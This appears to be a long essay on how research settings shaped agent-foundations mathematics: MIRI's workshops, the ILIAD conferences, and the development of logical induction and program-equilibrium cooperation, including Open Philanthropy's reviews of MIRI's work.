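The year at Princeton took about 750 weeks of researchers' time, with about 25 members staying for roughly 30 weeks each. That is as much as 25 AIM workshops, but some of the members' work would have been very hard to fit into those workshops. They built a tool in one term and used it in the next, and the homotopy theorists could use the results of one month's proofs to choose what to try the following month. Aczel's group had time to find that its first approach wasn't working, and might well have written no book if its members had gone home after a few good arguments.

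It is less clear that they all had to be in the same place. Participants saw each other every day at seminars, at meals and on walks, and sometimes wrote together around one table. One of the main writers later thought an online group could also have done the work if a few people with a shared vision were free to edit everything. Polymath's reliance on Gowers and Tao supports this view. But the people in Princeton spent much of their time creating notation, which was already settled when the Polymath participants started.

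The year depended heavily on the univalence axiom, a model in which it held and a body of formal proofs, all of which the participants brought with them. They could therefore tell whether a convention or a new definition was useful by trying to prove things with it. For this reason, the year is strong evidence that a long residential group can develop a new theory, agree on most of its conventions and teach it to others, but it provides little evidence about whether such a group could have come up with univalence. Researchers planning a similar year on agency would start without an idea as definite as Voevodsky's, and might spend most of the year looking for one.

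## Workshops on agent foundations: MIRI from 2012 to 2018 and ILIAD from 2024

Researchers in agent foundations have often met without an idea as definite as Voevodsky's. MIRI held a workshop for four people in November 2012, and in 2013 it cut back public outreach to concentrate on mathematical research, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. By July 2018 it had held 27 workshops, all but one in Berkeley. Since 2024 a different group has organised the much larger ILIAD conferences, which some of the same people attend.

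### Twenty-seven workshops

The table comes from MIRI's *Research Workshops*, a list of dates, participants and topics. People count as returning if their names appear under an earlier workshop. The one exception is a participant in the August 2016 logic workshop who has no earlier entry but counts as returning because MIRI described all nine participants as veterans.

| Workshop | Length | People | Returning | Documented result |
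| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2012 | 8 days | 4 | – | Probabilistic reflection principle |
| April 2013 | 22 days | 12 | 4 of 12 | Paper on robust cooperation; better reflection principle |
| July 2013 | 7 days | 8 | 5 of 8 | Proof that one way of learning mathematical facts goes wrong |
| September 2013 | 7 days | 11 | 3 of 11 | Toy problems in decision theory |
| November 2013 (Oxford) | 7 days | 11 | 5 of 11 | Partial results, taken further in December |
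| December 2013 | 7 days | 13 | 7 of 13 | Seven short reports |
| May 2014 | 9 days | 9 | 9 of 9 | At least one technical report |
| May–August 2015, six introductory workshops | 3 days each | 9–11 each | 29 of 64 | Projects described in online posts |
| April 2016, type theory | 3 days | 8 | 5 of 8 | None listed |
| May–June 2016, four colloquium workshops | 1–2 days each | 14–20 each | No names listed | None listed |
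| August 2016, logic | 3 days | 9 | 9 of 9 | None listed |
| August 2016–April 2017, four on machine learning | 2–3 days each | 8–17 each | 26 of 46 | None listed |
| November 2016, logic | 3 days | 13 | 12 of 13 | None listed |
| March 2017, agent foundations | 2 days | 11 | 4 of 11 | None listed |
| November 2017, alignment approaches | 2 days | 10 | 10 of 10 | None listed |
| July 2018, alignment approaches | 3 days | 13 | 3 of 13 | None listed |

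The seven workshops up to May 2014 each lasted at least a week, and none of the later ones lasted more than three days. MIRI named some result or follow-up for every workshop up to the end of 2015, but only topics of discussion after that. Shorter meetings may well have produced less, but MIRI had also changed their purpose. It used the 2015 series to introduce outsiders to its problems, and participants in four of the later workshops looked for safety problems that researchers could study in existing machine learning systems.

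MIRI's list doesn't include costs or a reason for stopping in 2018, but it can be used to make a rough estimate of the time people spent at the workshops. MIRI planned for all twelve participants to attend the first nine days of the April 2013 workshop and for only the original four to stay on. If they did, and participants in the other workshops stayed to the end, the first seven workshops took about 82 person-weeks, about a ninth of the time spent on the Princeton year on univalent foundations.

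### Löb's theorem and the problem of successors

The first workshop was about an obstacle to Vingean reflection. Suppose an AI acts only on what it can prove, and it wants to build a successor that uses the same formal system S. Before trusting the successor, it would like to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. This means proving □φ → φ for every statement φ, where □φ means "there is a proof of φ in S".

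**Löb's theorem** makes this impossible. It applies to any formal system S that includes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers:

If S proves □φ → φ, then S proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, a system that proves □φ → φ for every φ, which only expresses confidence in its own proofs, also proves every φ, including 1 = 2. A consistent system can therefore prove this only for the proofs of weaker systems. An AI that insisted on such a proof for its successor would have to give it weaker mathematics than its own, and the successor would have to do the same to the next one. MIRI's researchers named this the Löbian obstacle.

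Paul Christiano, then at UC Berkeley, thought that probabilities might help. Alfred Tarski had proved in 1936 that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences, because someone could then write a sentence in it that amounts to "this sentence is not true". Christiano's idea was that a system might still be able to describe its own probabilities. Let P(φ) be the probability that the system gives to φ, and let P('φ') be the system's own term for that number. The **reflection principle**, as Yudkowsky, in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, states it, is that for all a and b

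a < P(φ) < b ⇒ P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

In words, if the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, the system is certain that it does.

Yudkowsky tests the principle on a sentence W, which reads "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If the system gives W a probability of 20%, then by the principle it is certain that this probability lies between 10% and 30%. It is therefore certain that W is true and must give W 100%, which contradicts the 20%. If the system instead gives W 50%, it is certain that the probability lies between 40% and 60%. It is therefore certain that W is false and must give W 0%, which contradicts the 50%.

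The only consistent value is exactly 30%. That should make W false, but the system can't conclude this, because the principle lets it be certain only about ranges. It is certain that the number lies between 29.999% and 30.001%. Within that range, it assigns a probability of 30% to the number being slightly below 30% and 70% to its being slightly above. The group used a fixed-point theorem to prove that some assignment of probabilities to all sentences obeys the principle.

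The proof gave no method for calculating these probabilities. The group had also not shown how an AI could use them to trust a successor, so Yudkowsky cautioned that the original obstacle remained.

According to Yudkowsky, Christiano arrived at the workshop with the idea of a consistent probabilistic reflection principle, and the four participants spent the week proving that one version after another either couldn't work or wouldn't help a self-modifying AI. A version that looked as if it might work emerged a day after the workshop was due to end. Yudkowsky thought that without the hope of solving the AI problem, the group would have produced only more impossibility results.

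MIRI posted its *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) in March, four months after the workshop, and readers began checking it online. One noticed that the main theorem was trivial as stated. The group had only left out a prime mark, and the proof was of a stronger statement. Another reader found a problem with the principle itself. An agent choosing between a sure payoff of 5 and a 90% chance of 10, which is worth 9 on average, can take the 5 and still obey the principle. This is because the agent gives probability zero to choosing the other option, and the principle then hardly restricts what it expects would happen if it did. The principle was therefore not enough to determine which probabilities an agent should use. A third participant had run into similar cases.

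One person had the idea before the workshop, a closed group of four found a version that survived their objections, and people on an open forum caught mistakes and tested the result on decisions. The workshop mostly helped fix the definition. Christiano and the others learned from each of the week's many failures what the next version had to avoid.

### Two programs that cooperate

The three-week workshop in April 2013 produced the best-known result of the series, the work discussed in Levine's survey on a Prisoner's Dilemma whose players are programs that can read each other's source code.

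Game theorists had known since the 1980s that a program could safely cooperate with exact copies of itself by comparing its opponent's code with its own and defecting if they differ. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy's code would make the other defect. Programs could instead simulate each other, but two programs that did this would never finish, because each would have to simulate the other's simulation of itself.

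*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes FairBot, a program that cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

It is less obvious why two FairBots cooperate with each other. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

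1. By the definition of FairBot, □B → A and □A → B. If there is a proof that one cooperates, the other cooperates.
2. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can prove A and can prove B. By step 1, both programs then cooperate. So □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. Peano arithmetic can prove step 2, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B".

Both programs therefore find a proof and cooperate. This works even if they use different programming languages or somewhat different axioms, because the argument depends only on what the programs do. Löb's theorem, which prevents an AI from proving that its successor is trustworthy, here allows two programs to cooperate. FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect, and this asymmetry rules out mutual defection, which might otherwise seem equally consistent.

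FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could safely get more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore introduced PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It looks for this second proof in Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs the axiom to prove that FairBot defects against an unconditional defector, which requires ruling out a false proof that the defector cooperates, because Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators.

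Much of this work began before the workshop. Vladimir Slepnev had already proved that FairBot cooperates with itself in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues reproduced the proof with his permission. In its list, MIRI credits the participants with improving on earlier work by Patrick LaVictoire, who was at the University of Wisconsin and became one of the paper's six authors. All six attended the workshop. The paper also covers a general class of programs whose behaviour depends only on what they can prove about each other. Two of the authors wrote software that works out how any two of these programs will play against each other. The group found no convincing sense in which one of the programs is the best.

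Later researchers have used the paper. Critch, who also attended the workshop, published the version with limited proof lengths in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019, according to the references in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). An appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still uses FairBot and Löb's theorem to show how cooperation can be stable. By the signs of progress that matter in this field, this is the strongest case for MIRI's workshops. It shows that researchers who spend a few weeks together can turn one person's theorem and another's partial theory into something that others use. It is weaker evidence that people at a workshop can come up with the initial ideas.

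### Writing up the results

The paper on cooperation took nine months to appear, and another result took much longer. In July 2013, eight people worked partly on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. One natural approach is to grow more confident in a general claim as it passes more tests, as scientists do. For example, one can check one even number after another to see whether it is the sum of two primes. The participants proved that this approach can go badly wrong for a more complicated type of claim.

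Claims of the simpler type, Π₁, have the form "every number passes this test", where the test can be carried out by calculation. Π₂ claims have the form "for every number there is another number that passes such a test with it". The twin prime conjecture is a Π₂ claim, since it holds if there is a pair of twin primes above every number. The participants showed that a method that becomes certain of every true Π₁ claim can end up giving true Π₂ claims a probability of zero. Will Sawin and Abram Demski wrote a report, which MIRI released only in December 2014, 17 months after the workshop, and announced along with two newer reports (MIRI 2014).

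MIRI tried to shorten these delays at the December 2013 workshop. Participants set aside time during the week and in the days after it to write up their results while they were still fresh, in what Fallenstein's *Results from MIRI's December workshop* calls "quick and somewhat dirty form". The following week, Fallenstein published links to seven short reports written by five of the thirteen participants.

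One theme was again probability in mathematics. Suppose that a property holds for exactly 90% of the numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰, and someone picks a number in that range for which the property is hard to check. A reasonable method should assign a probability of about 90% to the claim that this number has the property. The best existing proposal, by Demski, did not do this, and a report by Jeremy Hahn was about how to learn from this sort of evidence. The other reports were mostly about self-trust. In one, Fallenstein described an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves that the next is consistent, so a chain of successors, each using a weaker theory than the last, need never end.

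The reports were published quickly, but MIRI noted that several built on the July and November workshops and on research that Christiano, Fallenstein and others had done in between. A workshop could evidently yield results that people had been working towards for months. The mathematician Nik Weaver also came for the first day to present a paper responding to MIRI's work, and Fallenstein wrote comments on one of its main ideas. It was useful to have a critic present, as it was when Gödel visited Princeton, though there is no sign that Weaver's visit had a comparable effect.

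The September 2013 workshop had tried to help with an earlier stage, deciding which questions to ask. Its participants brainstormed "well-posed problems" in decision theory and came up with new toy problems, including a variant of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when a reliable predictor has already acted on a forecast of the choice. They also made some progress on formalising updateless decision theory, which tries to specify how an agent should choose in such cases. In its entry for the week, MIRI says that these results "are still being written up in various forms" and names no paper. Eight of the eleven participants were new to the workshops, which may have slowed them down, but choosing questions also leaves less to publish than proving a theorem.

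### Veterans and newcomers

MIRI invited only veterans to the nine-day workshop in May 2014, so the nine participants didn't need an introduction to the problems. MIRI (2014) announced that the workshop would focus on decision theory and on "tiling" agents, which can approve successors similar to themselves. The participants produced at least one technical report, but nothing that became as well known as the work on cooperation.

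Each of the six introductory workshops in 2015 brought together people from several backgrounds for three days on decision theory, logical uncertainty or Vingean reflection. Participants discussed open problems and started projects, which some of them continued in online posts. The workshops took about 27 person-weeks in total and brought in 35 people who don't appear earlier on the list. At least nine of them came back for a later workshop.

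Two of the nine, Scott Garrabrant (then at UCLA) and Sam Eisenstat (then at Twitter), had attended the first introductory workshop in May 2015. Garrabrant became the lead author of the paper on logical induction in 2016, and both eventually worked for MIRI. Meeting them probably mattered more than anything proved at these workshops, though either might have found another way into the field.

The workshops seem to have helped MIRI find much of its research staff. At least nine people, including Fallenstein, Soares, LaVictoire, Critch, Jessica Taylor and Demski, first appear on the list with another affiliation and later appear under MIRI's name. Working on a problem with someone for a week is a much better test of their ability than an interview. Organisers who judge workshops only by the papers they produce will miss this effect, which may have lasted longer than any of the results.

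MIRI also ran a Summer Fellows Program, where everyone attending had all of July 10, 2018 to write posts for the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research discussion. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) collects the 28 resulting posts. Their topics range from the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about probability, to whether two agents with the same source code can have different goals.

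The programme held another writing day in August 2019, after the last workshop on MIRI's list. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (Pace, 2019) includes several posts by Wentworth, one of them about how logical induction relates to markets. Writing days like these get half-formed ideas written down with little effort. The number of posts is little evidence of their quality, but other people could at least read and criticise them, which they couldn't do with the September 2013 results while those remained unwritten.

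### ILIAD: larger meetings without a fixed agenda

The first ILIAD conference took place in Berkeley from August 28 to September 3, 2024, with about 120 people. It was much larger than a small closed workshop, although people still had to apply. *Announcing ILIAD* described a mix of planned tracks and sessions that participants would propose and lead. Agent foundations was one of several topics, along with mathematical theories of how neural networks learn. The confirmed speakers included Garrabrant, Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy, another of the newcomers from MIRI's 2015 workshops.

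The organisers let participants decide the programme of the second conference (*Announcing ILIAD2*). More than 100 people attended the five-day event in Berkeley in August 2025, according to the conference's own page, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance*. For the third, from August 3 to 7, 2026, the organisers planned for 150 to 200 people. Tickets were free, and people could apply for help with travel and accommodation (*Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID*).

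An open programme suits a field whose researchers can't agree on its problems, because nobody has to choose a question for everyone else. It also makes ILIAD hard to evaluate, because the conference has no stated goal that organisers can check progress against, as they can after a week-long AIM workshop.

ILIAD's most visible output is its proceedings. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, describe the first issue, which contained nine papers and came out eight months after the conference. They called the delay "silly" and thought it should be two months at most. They had asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, assigned at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. They were still satisfied with the quality of the papers. For the second issue they planned to pay about $200 for a useful review and have a reviewer write a second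 abstract for each paper, explaining who should read it and why.

Riedel attended MIRI's 2015 workshop on Vingean reflection, and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote one of the posts on its 2018 writing day. Riedel has since become a managing editor of a new journal for theoretical alignment research. In *An Alignment Journal Coming Soon*, MacKinlay and Riedel plan to use paid reviews and reviewers' abstracts there too, and a comment below the announcement describes ILIAD as a precursor. A later post, *An Alignment Journal Features and Policies*, criticises workshops for having poor quality filters, costing a lot to attend and not providing the formal publications that help researchers' careers. These are fair criticisms of workshops as a way of checking and spreading results, but they matter less for people who are still looking for a definition and mainly need someone to argue with.

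### From a conversation to a paper

*Research Reflections*, a late-2025 essay by someone who had worked on AI safety for a decade, traces one ILIAD paper to a particular conversation. It begins with a complaint that researchers in a pre-paradigmatic field each follow their own taste, so partners who start with a common project slowly drift apart.

In spring 2025 the essay's author spoke at an agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon University, giving roughly the same talk as in the previous year. Garrabrant discussed it with the author afterwards. They had had similar conversations before, but this time the author came away with a definite idea to work on. The author developed it over the summer in a paper for ILIAD, which unexpectedly drew on two of Garrabrant's earlier theories and on Critch's work on the boundaries of agents. Garrabrant later explained that he had meant something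 significantly different. The misunderstanding seems to have done no harm, since the author is now interested in both versions.

The conference where they talked belongs to a smaller series. Iliad planned the 2026 meeting for about 35 people over five days (*Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*). Gietelink Oldenziel describes Iliad as an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, and it also offers a fellowship. In this one case, the larger meeting provided a reason to finish writing up an idea that came from the smaller one.

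Eisenstat also wrote "Condensation", a paper about the nature of concepts, for ILIAD in 2025. The essay's author had found Eisenstat's thinking on the subject murky for several years and considered the paper important. Its mathematics extends Wentworth's theory of how different minds might arrive at the same abstractions, although Eisenstat disagrees with some of the philosophy behind that theory. Both ILIAD papers use random variables. The essay's author preferred Eisenstat's definition of them and hoped to rewrite the other paper in the same way.

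The author saw these connections as a sign that agent foundations might be converging, and reported that at least one other attendee, Steve Petersen, was also excited about bringing together several theories of abstraction. One researcher adopting another's definition is a sign of progress. But the author says they regularly discuss their work with Eisenstat and Garrabrant, so this convergence is much weaker evidence than Turing's agreement with the researchers at Princeton. The evidence would be stronger if people outside this circle arrived at the same definitions, or used them to prove something they already cared about.

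## Logical induction: one result followed from first post to paper

Logical induction is a well-documented case of researchers in agent foundations turning a vague question into a theorem. Scott Garrabrant, the lead author of the 2016 paper, later wrote *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, which gives dates for the work and records where most of the steps happened. The account relies on memory, and Garrabrant is unsure of some details. The work took a little over three years, from a forum post in June 2013 to the paper in September 2016.

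### A meet-up and a local group

The post, Garrabrant's first on the forum LessWrong, was about how to combine different probabilities for the same event. A reasoner might give different probabilities to two claims, then discover that the claims are logically equivalent and so need a single probability. Garrabrant developed this into a proposal for logical uncertainty. The procedure repeatedly finds a set of mathematical sentences whose probabilities should add up to 1 but don't, and shifts those probabilities towards values that do. Garrabrant conjectured that the probabilities would converge, but had not proved it.

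In December 2013 Garrabrant described the proposal to Abram Demski, whom Garrabrant knew only as a smart person at the local LessWrong meet-up. Demski thought it was either wrong or equivalent to one of Demski's own. Garrabrant came to agree, and thought Demski's version was better. Demski turned out to be almost the only other person working on the problem in this way. Garrabrant had not yet contacted MIRI, even to apply for a workshop, so this lucky meeting probably brought the work to MIRI's attention.

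In April 2014 the two started the first MIRIx group, a local meeting about MIRI's research problems. People in other cities could host their own. The announcement of the *Second MIRIxLosAngeles meeting* invited anyone interested to spend a Saturday in June on how an agent should assign probabilities to logical statements, with MIRI paying for food. Sam Eisenstat ran a similar group at Waterloo. *MIRIxUW workshop report* (Eisenstat, 2015) describes a February meeting where four people discussed three papers on logical uncertainty. *Notes for the next MIRIxUW workshop* (Eisenstat, 2015) proposed comparing which desirable properties each method had. These groups were open to newcomers, but in practice they were more like very small, recurring workshops.

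Garrabrant and Demski first found that under Garrabrant's proposal, learning a new fact could drastically lower a probability when it shouldn't, so they gave the proposal up.

### The Benford test

In August 2014 Garrabrant and Demski visited MIRI to talk about logical uncertainty with Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Christiano. They presented the proposal even though they had abandoned it. The conversation also turned to the probability that a very late digit of π is 0. Soon afterwards, Garrabrant gave the Los Angeles group a new project, the **Benford test**, based on the same kind of question.

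The name comes from Benford's law. In many collections of numbers of widely varying size, about 30.1% (log₁₀ 2) of the numbers begin with the digit 1. For example, three of the ten powers of 2 from 2 to 1,024 begin with 1 (16, 128 and 1,024). Garrabrant's example used Ackermann's function, whose values soon become far too large to write out. Each value has a definite first digit, but a reasoner with limited time can't work it out. Unless there is some shortcut, the sensible probability that the digit is 1 is about 30.1%.

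In the general test, an algorithm has a limited time to compute on day n before it must give a probability to the nth sentence on some list. If some of these sentences form a sequence whose truth looks random to every program that runs fast enough, the algorithm's probabilities on that sequence must approach the proportion of its sentences that are true.

Existing methods had trouble with this kind of pattern. In the example from *Results from MIRI's December workshop* where the right answer is about 90%, Demski's proposal gives about 50%. The Los Angeles group tried for six months to find anything that passed the Benford test, without success. In March 2015 Garrabrant found an algorithm that passed the test, but considered it "really hacky and ugly". Writing it up was going to be a chore, so Garrabrant asked MIRI for a summer job to do it and became a contractor instead.

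The question came partly from the visit to MIRI, since the Benford test is a precise version of something the visitors and their hosts had discussed. Garrabrant and the local group took about seven months to turn it into a well-posed problem and find the first solution. They met as volunteers, and MIRI was not yet paying Garrabrant.

### Two algorithms that didn't fit together

Garrabrant first attended a MIRI workshop in May 2015. The workshop set aside time for participants to write posts for the research forum agentfoundations.org, and writing posts became a major part of how Garrabrant stayed motivated. Around this time, Garrabrant noticed a serious flaw in the algorithm that passed the Benford test. The probability it assigned to an individual sentence might never converge.

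Demski's method had the opposite strengths. Its probabilities settled on values that were logically consistent with one another, a property called **limit coherence**. If P∞(φ) is the value that the probability of φ eventually approaches, limit coherence requires that

- P∞(φ) = 1 if φ is provable;
- P∞(φ) = 0 if φ is refutable;
- P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ) if it is provable that φ and ψ are not both true.

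These conditions apply only to the limit, so a method can satisfy them and still be useless at any particular time. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a reasoner who is 100% sure both that a program will output 0 and that it will output 1, and who corrects this only after running it.

Garrabrant next wanted a single algorithm with both properties. At MIRI's first summer fellows programme, in July, Garrabrant defined an intermediate target called inductive coherence, a stronger form of limit coherence meant to encourage good behaviour before the limit. Garrabrant didn't find an algorithm that achieved it, but a couple of months later Fallenstein showed that a modified version of Demski's algorithm did.

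In November Garrabrant presented a cleaner solution to the Benford test at a seminar in Berkeley. It combined the predictions of many hypotheses, each of which could "sleep" on days when it had no useful prediction. Garrabrant joined MIRI's staff full time in December and made the Benford test harder, so that this solution failed it. The next solution came in January 2016 and used a lemma that Jessica Taylor, a colleague at MIRI, had proved for another purpose.

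### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant had the decisive idea on the way to work in February 2016. Both properties follow from treating probabilities as prices and requiring that nobody can get rich by trading at them.

A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives a sentence a probability of 30% has to buy and sell shares in it at 30 cents. A reasoner who fails the Benford test therefore gives traders one way to profit. Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing shares at 50 cents in claims that a huge number begins with 1. A trader can sell the reasoner one share in each of a thousand such claims for $500 in total. About 301 of the claims are true, so the trader pays out about $301 and keeps about $199.

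A failure of limit coherence also gives a trader a way to profit. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine two sentences, φ and ψ. No one can ever prove either one, but someone has proved that at least one of them is true. If φ costs 20 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, a trader can buy ten shares of each for $5. Whichever sentence is true, the shares are worth at least $10. The trader can repeat this as often as they like while the prices stay wrong.

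Turning this into a definition requires a way to value bets on sentences whose truth nobody knows yet. Each day, a slow process of deduction adds to a list of proved theorems. A "world" assigns true or false to every sentence, and is plausible on a given day if it does not contradict that day's list by the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". A trader **exploits** the market if the values of their net worth, across all days and all worlds plausible on those days, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit.

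For example, suppose that the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is stuck at 50 cents, a trader buys one share every day, and the sentence joins the list of theorems on day 10. Until then, the sentence is false in some plausible worlds and the shares are worthless there, so after nine purchases the trader's net worth could be as low as –$4.50. From day 10, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so the trader's net worth is 50 cents for every share bought, or $5 on day 10 and $50 on day 100. The trader exploits the market because this net worth eventually exceeds any given amount while the possible losses never go below –$4.50.

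Someone who did the same with a sentence that nobody can ever prove or refute would not be exploiting the market, because they would get richer every day in some plausible worlds but poorer every day in others, with no limit on their losses.

A market is a **logical inductor** if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it takes to choose its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. This restriction makes the definition achievable. Philosophers had long argued that a rational person should never be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Meeting that standard would take unlimited knowledge of logic, because anyone who knows a logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can make such a book.

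Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that some of these ideas were decades old. Ian Hacking had called for a weaker version of the Dutch book requirement in 1967, and in 2013 Scott Aaronson had argued that solving logical uncertainty would require complexity theory. Other researchers had used betting markets to design a learning algorithm. The new step was to combine these ideas into one exact condition. Two years of failed and partial solutions had shown Garrabrant what it needed to achieve.

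### Sentences about their own price

The remaining obstacle resembled the problem with Christiano's reflection principle. Let χ be the sentence "The price of χ in this market is less than 50 cents." A trader should buy χ if it costs less than 50 cents, because it is then true, and sell it otherwise, because it is then false. A trader who switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents will profit at any price the market sets.

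When Garrabrant told colleagues at MIRI about the market idea, Taylor was the first to see that they could solve this by requiring traders to change their orders continuously as prices change. For example, a continuous trader might buy ten shares of χ at 40 cents and one at 49 cents, do nothing at 50 cents, and sell one at 51 cents. Any continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

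Every day, the algorithm combines the strategies of a growing number of traders into a single "supertrader" and uses this fact to set prices at which the supertrader has no profitable trade. On the day of the original idea, Garrabrant and Taylor proved that there are prices that no continuous trader can exploit, and that this was enough for limit coherence and for passing the Benford test.

In Garrabrant's view, the "meat" of the work was finished that day. The researchers spent the next six months cleaning up the theory, and for much of that time they weren't sure whether they wanted to publish it. The resulting paper is more than 120 pages long.

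### What followed from the definition

According to Eisenstat's notes, MIRI's January 2015 overview listed eight requirements for good reasoning about mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues listed seventeen. They designed their algorithm to meet only two, that it be computable and hard to exploit, and then proved that ten others follow.

One of the ten is that the algorithm should learn patterns before anyone can prove them. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. The only way to prove it for a given number n is to run the program on n, which takes 2ⁿ days. For n = 20, that is over a million days. Once a logical inductor has learned the pattern, it gives the claim for n a high probability by day n, which for n = 20 is more than a million days before the proof. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa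 Ramanujan's conjectures after enough of them had turned out to be right. The theorem guarantees that the inductor will eventually learn the pattern, but not that it will do so by day 20.

The algorithm also fails some of the requirements, such as becoming certain of a true general claim after seeing enough examples. Sawin and Demski had already shown, in their report from the July 2013 workshop, that no computable method with certain other reasonable properties can do this. The workshop therefore helped show which requirement to give up. The algorithm is also extremely inefficient and does not choose which questions are worth thinking about. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

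The ten properties are fairly good evidence for the definition. Several of them date from the 1950s and 1960s, so nobody chose them to make logical induction look good. But unlike Turing's definition of computability, logical induction had no independently developed equivalent, so there is less reason to think it is the uniquely correct definition.

### What each setting contributed

The idea about markets came to one person working alone, but it drew on earlier contributions from a critic, a small group and several colleagues. Garrabrant was trying to combine two methods. One was Demski's, and the other had passed a test that came out of the conversation at MIRI. Fallenstein and Taylor solved problems within months or on the same day, probably because they already knew the definitions.

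Garrabrant's job at MIRI was probably the most useful setting. From March 2015 MIRI paid Garrabrant to continue with a problem Garrabrant had chosen. This was close to a long individual fellowship, but with daily access to people working on similar questions. The key idea came about eleven months later. Garrabrant credits the May 2015 workshop with little more than the habit of writing posts, and the summer programme with one useful definition. These short events seem to have helped mainly because Garrabrant kept working on the same problem between them.

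Garrabrant went through at least four algorithms or proposals before the final one, and a workshop that ended after any of them would have produced only an ugly or incomplete result. This suggests that organisers should not expect a finished result from a single event, though one success is not enough to tell how often such settings work.

### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016, while this research was still under way, the funder Open Philanthropy reviewed five results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months. Four concerned logical uncertainty: a paper on inductive coherence, a paper on learning statistical patterns ("Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays"), an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy on "optimal predictors", and logical induction. The fifth was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on software that proves theorems about its own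 reasoning.

The reviewers were seven computer science professors, a graduate student and four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and had many conversations with MIRI's staff. At the end of the review, the advisers and Open Philanthropy's staff met for a day to compare impressions.

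The advisers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. They thought the total output was about what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years, and that a supervised student would have been substantially more productive. They also generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for making AI safe, especially if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy granted $500,000 for a year, having considered $1.5 million a year for two years. It gave the smaller grant partly because its own assessment was uncertain and because MIRI had drawn attention to the alignment problem early.

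The external reviewers did not assess logical induction, because MIRI had not written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after seeing a presentation. MIRI announced the grant on September 6, 2016, and the paper six days later.

### MIRI's predictions and reply

Before the reviews began, Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, had emailed Open Philanthropy predictions of what the external reviewers would think. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, published them:

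| Work | Bad | "Meh" | Good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inductive coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Asymptotic convergence | 35% | 57% | 8% |
| Optimal predictors | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Self-referential theorem proving | 25% | 65% | 10% |

The predictions were mostly accurate, although Soares had given the most successful of the four papers only a 10% chance of a good review. Soares also thought it unlikely that anyone would find serious technical flaws. One reviewer found several problems in the proofs of the paper on asymptotic convergence, but thought the authors could probably fix them. Taylor then published clarifications.

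Soares accepted much of the criticism. One reviewer wrote that the asymptotic convergence paper added very little to existing knowledge, and Soares agreed with nearly all of that review. Soares thought neither this paper nor the one on inductive coherence was very interesting alone, and that it mattered more that their methods didn't fit together. Before the reviews, Soares had said that the two papers should count as a single result, but the external reviewers assessed them separately.

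MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" but pointed out that the two papers had led directly to logical induction. This is a fair reply to the claim that the research direction was unproductive, though it doesn't answer the advisers' doubts that the work would make AI safer.

In comments also written before the reviews, Yudkowsky gave another reason to discount them. He expected the techniques that eventually matter to have very simple cores, which would look obvious to a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years. The idea behind logical induction is simple to state, but bad ideas can also look simple. An organisation that expects experts to be unimpressed even by good work needs some other way to show that its work is good.

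### The second review and renewal

A better test came once the paper was available. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) reports a "very positive" review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in that field and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was so excited about MIRI's technical work.

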